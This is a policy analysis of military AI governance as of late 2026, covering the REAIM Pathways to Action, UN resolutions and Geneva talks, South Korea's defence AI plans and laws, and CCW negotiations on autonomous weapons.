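South Korea was no longer the host but remained an organiser. With Spain and the Netherlands, it convened five regional consultations in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. It also helped fund UNIDIR's account of them, Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. States reported progress since 2024 on national AI strategies, legal reviews and procurement rules. They now wanted practical tools for applying the existing principles more than they wanted new ones. They also thought that arms companies and software firms should be more closely involved, because so much depends on how a system is designed. At each meeting, participants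 worked through a fictional scenario, deciding what assurances to require when buying, for instance, a decision-support system or a swarm of surveillance drones.

The outcome document, the Pathways to Action, reflects those requests. The text REAIM published in 2026 has 28 paragraphs, 21 of which list actions for governments, companies and others, whereas the Blueprint mostly affirmed principles. Under the document, armed forces should train operators on each system before they use it in operations, test and certify each system for defined uses, keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents. Each government might appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". The document also suggests that states exchange methods for legal reviews, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communication in a crisis. The Blueprint had named no such measures.

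The Pathways are also firmer on decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The appropriate level of human involvement depends on the circumstances, including the operator's training and fatigue. In one paragraph, the Pathways warn that AI may advance faster than the methods for testing it, and mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which neither earlier text mentioned.

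The Pathways give more detailed advice than the Blueprint but are no more binding. They "invite" states and others to act, often "as appropriate" or where "consistent with national security", and do not repeat the Blueprint's few commitments. They do not cover nuclear weapons, which RSIS finds unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why there was no binding agreement of the kind the Global Commission wanted, but it is a less convincing reason to drop even the Blueprint's mild wording on nuclear weapons, which four of those states had accepted in Seoul. Dropping it did not win the United States' support either.

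Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the Pathways on the closing day, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number had reached 40 by late February, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, still well short of the Blueprint's 61. The Pathways was the first REAIM text that neither China nor the United States endorsed.

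About two thirds of the 45 are European. South Korea, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore are the only ones from Asia east of the Gulf. Among the nuclear-armed states, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom endorsed the text. Austria, which had not joined the Call to Action, endorsed it too.

Delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements because they were unsure where relations between the United States and Europe were heading. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said others were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. If she is right, the organisers face a problem, because the consultations had asked for such policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind adversaries that accept none.

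### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The talks that resolution 80/58 had set up took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN meeting of states devoted to military AI. The states had a recent, concrete example to discuss. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, during air strikes on Iran between February and April.

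Civil-society groups and many governments argued that such systems speed up decisions, leaving less time for informed human judgement, and that AI errors could kill civilians or escalate a conflict. Some also feared that the technology would weaken compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Proposed responses ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. States reached no consensus on these proposals but largely agreed that they should keep talking. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed using the months before the Assembly's autumn session to consider what should follow.

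Most states wanted a new UN process, and for many the obvious form was an open-ended working group, a body that any member state can join, according to Just Security. The major powers took quite different positions:

- **The United States** stayed away, consistent with its view that the UN has no business deciding the future of AI.
- **Russia** attended and submitted a paper. It opposed binding measures but said it could accept a dialogue based on consensus that included all the big powers. It called REAIM "destructive", an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions.
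- **China** supported a new UN process and criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Just Security expects it to be cautious in practice about anything that would limit its own military advantages.

Russia's complaint about REAIM has some basis, since the organisers have excluded Russia from all three summits. Russia's own proposal to move the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission was hardly more constructive. Any state can block a decision there, and American objections to an agenda item on emerging technologies had already prevented formal meetings that year.

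During the exchanges, Kenya offered Nairobi as the venue for a fourth REAIM summit, planned for April 2027, according to Just Security. Kenya had co-hosted the Seoul summit and held two of the regional consultations. Some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last summit.

### The 2026 resolution

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved the third Korean-Dutch text with 171 votes in favour (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, South Korean government website). Its new element is a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

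| | 2024 (79/239) | 2025 (80/58) | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, First Committee | 165 | 163 or 166 | 171 |
| Main new step | Report by the Secretary-General | Three days of informal exchanges | "Structured dialogue" |
| United States | In favour | Against | Not clear |
| China | Neither against nor abstaining | In favour | Not clear |
| Russia | Against | Against | Not clear |

The phrase suggests something more regular than the three days in Geneva, but less than the working group that many states had wanted. It is not yet clear how often states will meet or whether they will adopt recommendations. The timing may explain the caution, since many governments wanted to know the future of the CCW talks on autonomous weapons before they agreed to a parallel process, and the CCW states did not meet until November. They then agreed to further talks without a firm commitment to regulate.

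The full Assembly has probably voted on the text as well, although no result had emerged by 5 December. Around 4 December it adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology, according to 万 and 曹's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026). The First Committee had approved that draft at the end of October, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The Assembly had therefore begun to act on the committee's work, and in 2025 it dealt with more than 60 of the committee's texts in a single morning.

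The dialogue is separate from the "new UN initiative" that AP described ten days before the committee's vote, in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). That initiative is a forum for people from governments, companies and universities, which UNIDIR runs within the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security it opened in June. It came out of the institute's own programme rather than the Korean-Dutch resolution. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what it would do. AP called it the first international forum of its kind, overlooking REAIM.

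Geiss also said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre. So the United States and Russia, which both voted against the 2025 resolution, had helped to pay for a UN body that studies military AI. They seem to object less to the subject than to a process in which other states could outvote them.

### Whether REAIM and a UN process compete

The same two governments now sponsor both tracks and present them as complementary. The Pathways describe REAIM as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that other forums can use, and say its main strength is bringing companies, engineers and officers together with diplomats. RSIS likewise calls it misleading to blame the UN track for the poor result in A Coruña, since the resolutions carry REAIM's ideas to a wider group of states. There is also a practical argument for keeping the summits, because Washington has rejected the UN's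 role outright but has only grown cooler towards REAIM. American officials joined the 2025 consultation for Europe and North America and attended A Coruña, but did not attend the Geneva exchanges.

Many states in the 2025 consultations said they preferred the UN for talks between governments, and Afina reports that participants did not want REAIM to duplicate or compete with it. Small foreign ministries have few people to send to meetings, and Just Security warns of "process fatigue" after a run of UN groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. It also says that too many overlapping forums would make a binding agreement harder to reach. A state that dislikes one forum can also claim that the subject belongs in another.

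Support in the UN's First Committee rose from 165 to 171 while endorsements of REAIM's texts fell from 61 to 45, but these numbers measure different things. A government can vote for further talks much more easily than it can endorse advice on how its armed forces should test and document their systems. A UN process could also lose its wider support once it turned to such details. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might draw in the United States and Russia, since either could then block an outcome it disliked. The CCW talks follow the same rule and have moved slowly.

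The two tracks can probably coexist if governments negotiate at the UN and REAIM concentrates on practice and contact with industry. Just Security suggests that the Nairobi summit could start by giving countries of the global south better access to the companies that develop the technology. RSIS goes further, proposing that REAIM stop producing outcome documents so that it can work on carrying out what states have already endorsed.

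## South Korea's own military AI, its laws and its votes on autonomous weapons

South Korea tested an armed robot at its border more than a decade before it co-hosted a summit on military AI. In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a sentry robot with a machine gun, built for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. The army tested it there in 2010. Its cameras and heat sensors could find and follow a person by day or night, and it could challenge an intruder to give a password.

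Accounts differ on whether a soldier had to give the order to fire. Samsung Techwin said that one in a control room did, but some descriptions of the gun mentioned an automatic mode that needed no order. Both could be true if the army left that mode off. In that case the human decision depended on a setting, and it matters who could change it and whether anyone kept a record. Hanwha bought Samsung Techwin in 2015, three years before the boycott of KAIST over its centre with another Hanwha firm.

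### Current programmes

In March 2023, a month after the Hague summit, the government announced Defence Innovation 4.0, a plan to turn the armed forces into an AI-based military power (김, 2023, *국방 AI 핵심기술개발 현황 분석과 발전 방안 고찰*). The main current document is the National AI Action Plan (*대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026), which the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry issued. It has 326 recommendations with deadlines, and the defence ministry leads 23 of them.

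One is to build a defence foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that the forces can adapt to many tasks, by the end of 2027. It will be based on a South Korean civilian model, and only domestic organisations may access the military's data. The ministry is also to have AI systems that work alongside soldiers and unmanned vehicles in non-combat roles by the end of 2029 and in combat roles by the end of 2030.

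Work on the computing for this has already begun. In July 2026 the ministry published specifications for an upgrade of its AI platform that would add processors and allow models to be trained on classified military data. The project has a budget of about 21.4 billion won and should take around 15 months once the contract is signed (강, 2026, *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수*). That is a tiny part of a defence budget of more than 60 trillion won, but the platform could support many other programmes.

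On 14 October 2026 the South Korean army announced an exercise at Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, that combined AI, robots and unmanned vehicles with ordinary troops, according to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). The magazine did not say that any of the equipment could attack without human approval.

The Action Plan gives a shortage of soldiers as a main reason for all this, projecting that the low birth rate will shrink the standing force from 450,000 to 350,000 by 2040. North Korea, which has more than a million troops, is the other reason. In October 2026, the defence ministry set out its plans for an AI-based force together with its response to North Korea's fortification of the border (이종윤, *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정*, 2026). Kwak Ki-ho, who heads the state's defence AI research institute, pointed to the wars in Iran and Ukraine and called the adoption of AI "a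 matter of survival" (정, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*, 2026).

The shortage of soldiers is a good argument for automating surveillance, logistics and paperwork. It is a weaker one for letting a machine decide to fire, because one operator can watch several sentry guns and still approve every shot. The threat from North Korea is a stronger reason to want faster decisions, since its artillery can reach Seoul and an operator may have very little time.

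### What the AI Basic Act leaves out

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 4 exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree.

The word "only" narrows the exemption, so a commercial model that both the army and hospitals use should remain under the act, at least for its civilian uses. But the executive issues presidential decrees without a vote in parliament, so the government that buys military AI also decides which systems are exempt. APC (2025), an international digital-rights network, and its Korean partner Jinbonet called the exemption "controversial" and listed it among the act's main problems, along with the lack of any prohibited uses of AI.

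Even without the exemption, the act's extra duties would probably not apply to a program that proposes targets. Those duties fall on companies that provide "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas that count as high-impact, including energy, medical devices, loan decisions and the police use of biometric data. None of them is military, though a decree can add further areas.

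Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, but none of those described by 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, deals with the defence exemption. The closest would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously endanger national security, but it does not address how South Korea's own forces use AI.

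### Rules for military AI

The exemption does not conflict with the Blueprint, which leaves national rules to each state. The European Union's AI Act also excludes military systems. The exemption leaves a gap only if no other rules do the same job for military AI.

Some of South Korea's existing rules partly cover military AI. The country has been a party since 1982 to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Its procurement law requires new weapons to be tested before the forces adopt them. It is less clear whether either covers decision-support software, which is not a weapon and may change with every update. The defence ministry can also issue internal directives, but it can rewrite them without asking parliament.

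The Defence Ministry wants a separate Defence AI Act and said in October 2026 that it aimed to have it enacted by the end of the year. In September, it presented the law as a basis for trust in military AI, alongside "sovereign AI" that South Korea develops and controls itself, according to 오 (2026), *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*. There is no sign that parliament had passed the act by 5 December, and it is unclear what duties it would impose on the ministry.

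The government also wants ministries to keep their AI laws consistent with the AI Basic Act. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said in November that this would let companies plan ahead and reassure the public (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). It is unclear what consistency would mean for military AI, which the Basic Act largely excludes. The Defence AI Act could borrow the Basic Act's ideas about safety and impact assessment, or it could mostly promote the technology.

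So far, South Korea has mainly set targets for the national rules, testing and oversight covered in paragraphs 8 and 10 of the Blueprint.

| Subject in the Blueprint | South Korea's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National strategy | In place: the Action Plan of February 2026 |
| National rules | General AI law exempts defence; Defence AI Act planned |
| Testing | Certification process planned for the defence foundation model; wider scheme to assess security and reliability due by the end of 2027 |
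| Monitoring | Regular attack exercises due from late 2026; a way to return to an earlier version of the model if errors appear |
| Training | Master's degrees in AI for officers and non-commissioned officers, due to start in 2027 |
| Oversight | Mainly inside the defence ministry |

This is more than many endorsers have, and the order is sensible, because the assessment scheme should be in place two to three years before the new systems enter service. But the Action Plan is mainly about whether a system works and resists hacking. Its tasks on security, unmanned systems and exports do not mention legal reviews of weapons or set a rule on human control. A targeting program could pass every reliability test and still leave an officer too little time to judge its proposals.

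The plan also calls for much faster procurement, noting that AI advances in cycles of three to six months while a traditional weapon takes more than ten years to acquire. The complaint is fair, but faster procurement leaves less time for testing, a dilemma the Call to Action described in 2023.

Oversight is the weakest part. In 2026 the ministry created a post of assistant minister to support the development and use of AI and other advanced technology. A draft defence ministry decree would give the holder a seat on the committee that decides on major weapons programmes, replacing the director-general for force policy. The official responsible for promoting AI would therefore help decide what the forces buy, which may speed up procurement but does not provide independent oversight.

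### Positions and votes on LAWS

South Korea has long preferred to apply existing law to autonomous weapons instead of negotiating a new treaty. In 2018 campaigners counted it, the United States, Russia, Israel and Australia among the few states that opposed opening treaty talks.

South Korea's position had become more constructive by 2023, when it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States in submitting draft articles to the CCW's expert group. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Commanders using other autonomous weapons would have to be able to anticipate and control the effects of an attack as that law requires. The proposal mostly restated existing obligations and did not call for a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons.

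South Korea voted for the General Assembly resolutions on LAWS that Austria sponsored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, which are separate from South Korea's own resolutions on military AI. The Austrian resolutions passed with 152 votes in favour in 2023, 166 in 2024 and 164 in 2025, when the United States voted against. South Korea's votes did not commit it to a treaty. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, the second arranged consultations in New York, and the third urged the CCW group to finish its work.

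The latest count from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, appears to refer to the 2026 vote. It is unclear how South Korea voted that year, though a change of position would be surprising.

### The text of September 2026

The CCW group had a mandate to draw up elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, South Korea's partner in REAIM, chaired the group and wrote the drafts. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft good enough to start negotiations, and a year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

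The group agreed on a final text in early September 2026. AFP called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, in the report published as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But the group paid for agreement by dropping many of the safeguards in the draft of June. 한겨레21 compared the two versions and found that these provisions had gone:

- States must be able to predict, trace and explain what a system does.
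- No one may use a system whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.
- States should not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that they cannot use lawfully.
- A system in operation may not substantially change its targets or mission without human approval.
- There should be limits on how many attacks a system can carry out by itself.

Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. Israel argued that humanitarian law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm before an attack, not a forecast of the weapon's effects, and the United States thought the clause on effects repeated another one. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection. US and Russian diplomats led the cuts during the last 15 hours of talks, according to anonymous sources cited in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop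 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026).

The clause on effects resembled the draft articles that South Korea and the United States had jointly sponsored in 2023, so removing it cut a principle that Seoul itself had proposed. The clause on targets and missions would have been relevant to a weapon like the SGR-A1 because it dealt with what a machine may change by itself after a soldier has set it up. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the session in Geneva, said the cuts would make it harder to trace what went wrong after an accident.

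### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Reuters reported in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Chronicle.lu, 2026) that about 100 of them wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ended after four in the morning.

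The states agreed to launch what the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called "the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, notes that some governments had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be binding. Thöni expects the talks to determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can allow but regulate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch was also disappointed.

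South Korea accepted this outcome, since the conference decided by consensus. Its earlier aims are less clear. Neither AFP nor Reuters, which named opponents of binding rules, mentioned South Korea. An instrument that separates forbidden weapons from regulated ones would fit the 2023 draft articles, and leaving its legal status open would suit a government that votes for talks on LAWS without campaigning for a treaty.

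### Sponsoring norms while selling weapons

Critics can point out that South Korea has put its diplomatic effort into non-binding texts while exempting defence from its AI law and building more autonomous systems. 한겨레21 wrote that the big military spenders are developing weapons that need less human involvement, and that South Korea is "no exception".

South Korea's export plans make the charge harder to dismiss. The Action Plan aims to make the country one of the world's four largest arms exporters by 2030, partly by fitting AI modules to its main weapons from 2028 to make them more competitive abroad. It also calls for a Korean equivalent of Palantir. South Korea's normal arms export licensing still applies, but the plan's export task sets no conditions on how buyers may use the AI. The transfer clause that was dropped from the Geneva text would have mattered more to a large exporter than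 to most states.

The government answers that a country with real military needs is well placed to write rules that armed forces will follow. Park Jin made a version of this argument in The Hague when he linked military AI to North Korea's weapons. In the First Committee in 2025, South Korea's deputy ambassador to the UN called for common principles for an era in which "light and shadow coexist" (Kim (2025), in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*) and described the Korean-Dutch resolution as part of a step-by-step process.

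This argument has some merit. Rules written only by states without advanced weapons would be easy for the others to ignore, and at the review conference a majority of about 100 states could achieve little under the consensus rule. But the argument is convincing only if South Korea applies such rules to its own forces. Its testing scheme is still a plan, and the Defence AI Act would support the government's case only if it required testing, legal reviews and human control in a way that someone outside the ministry could check.
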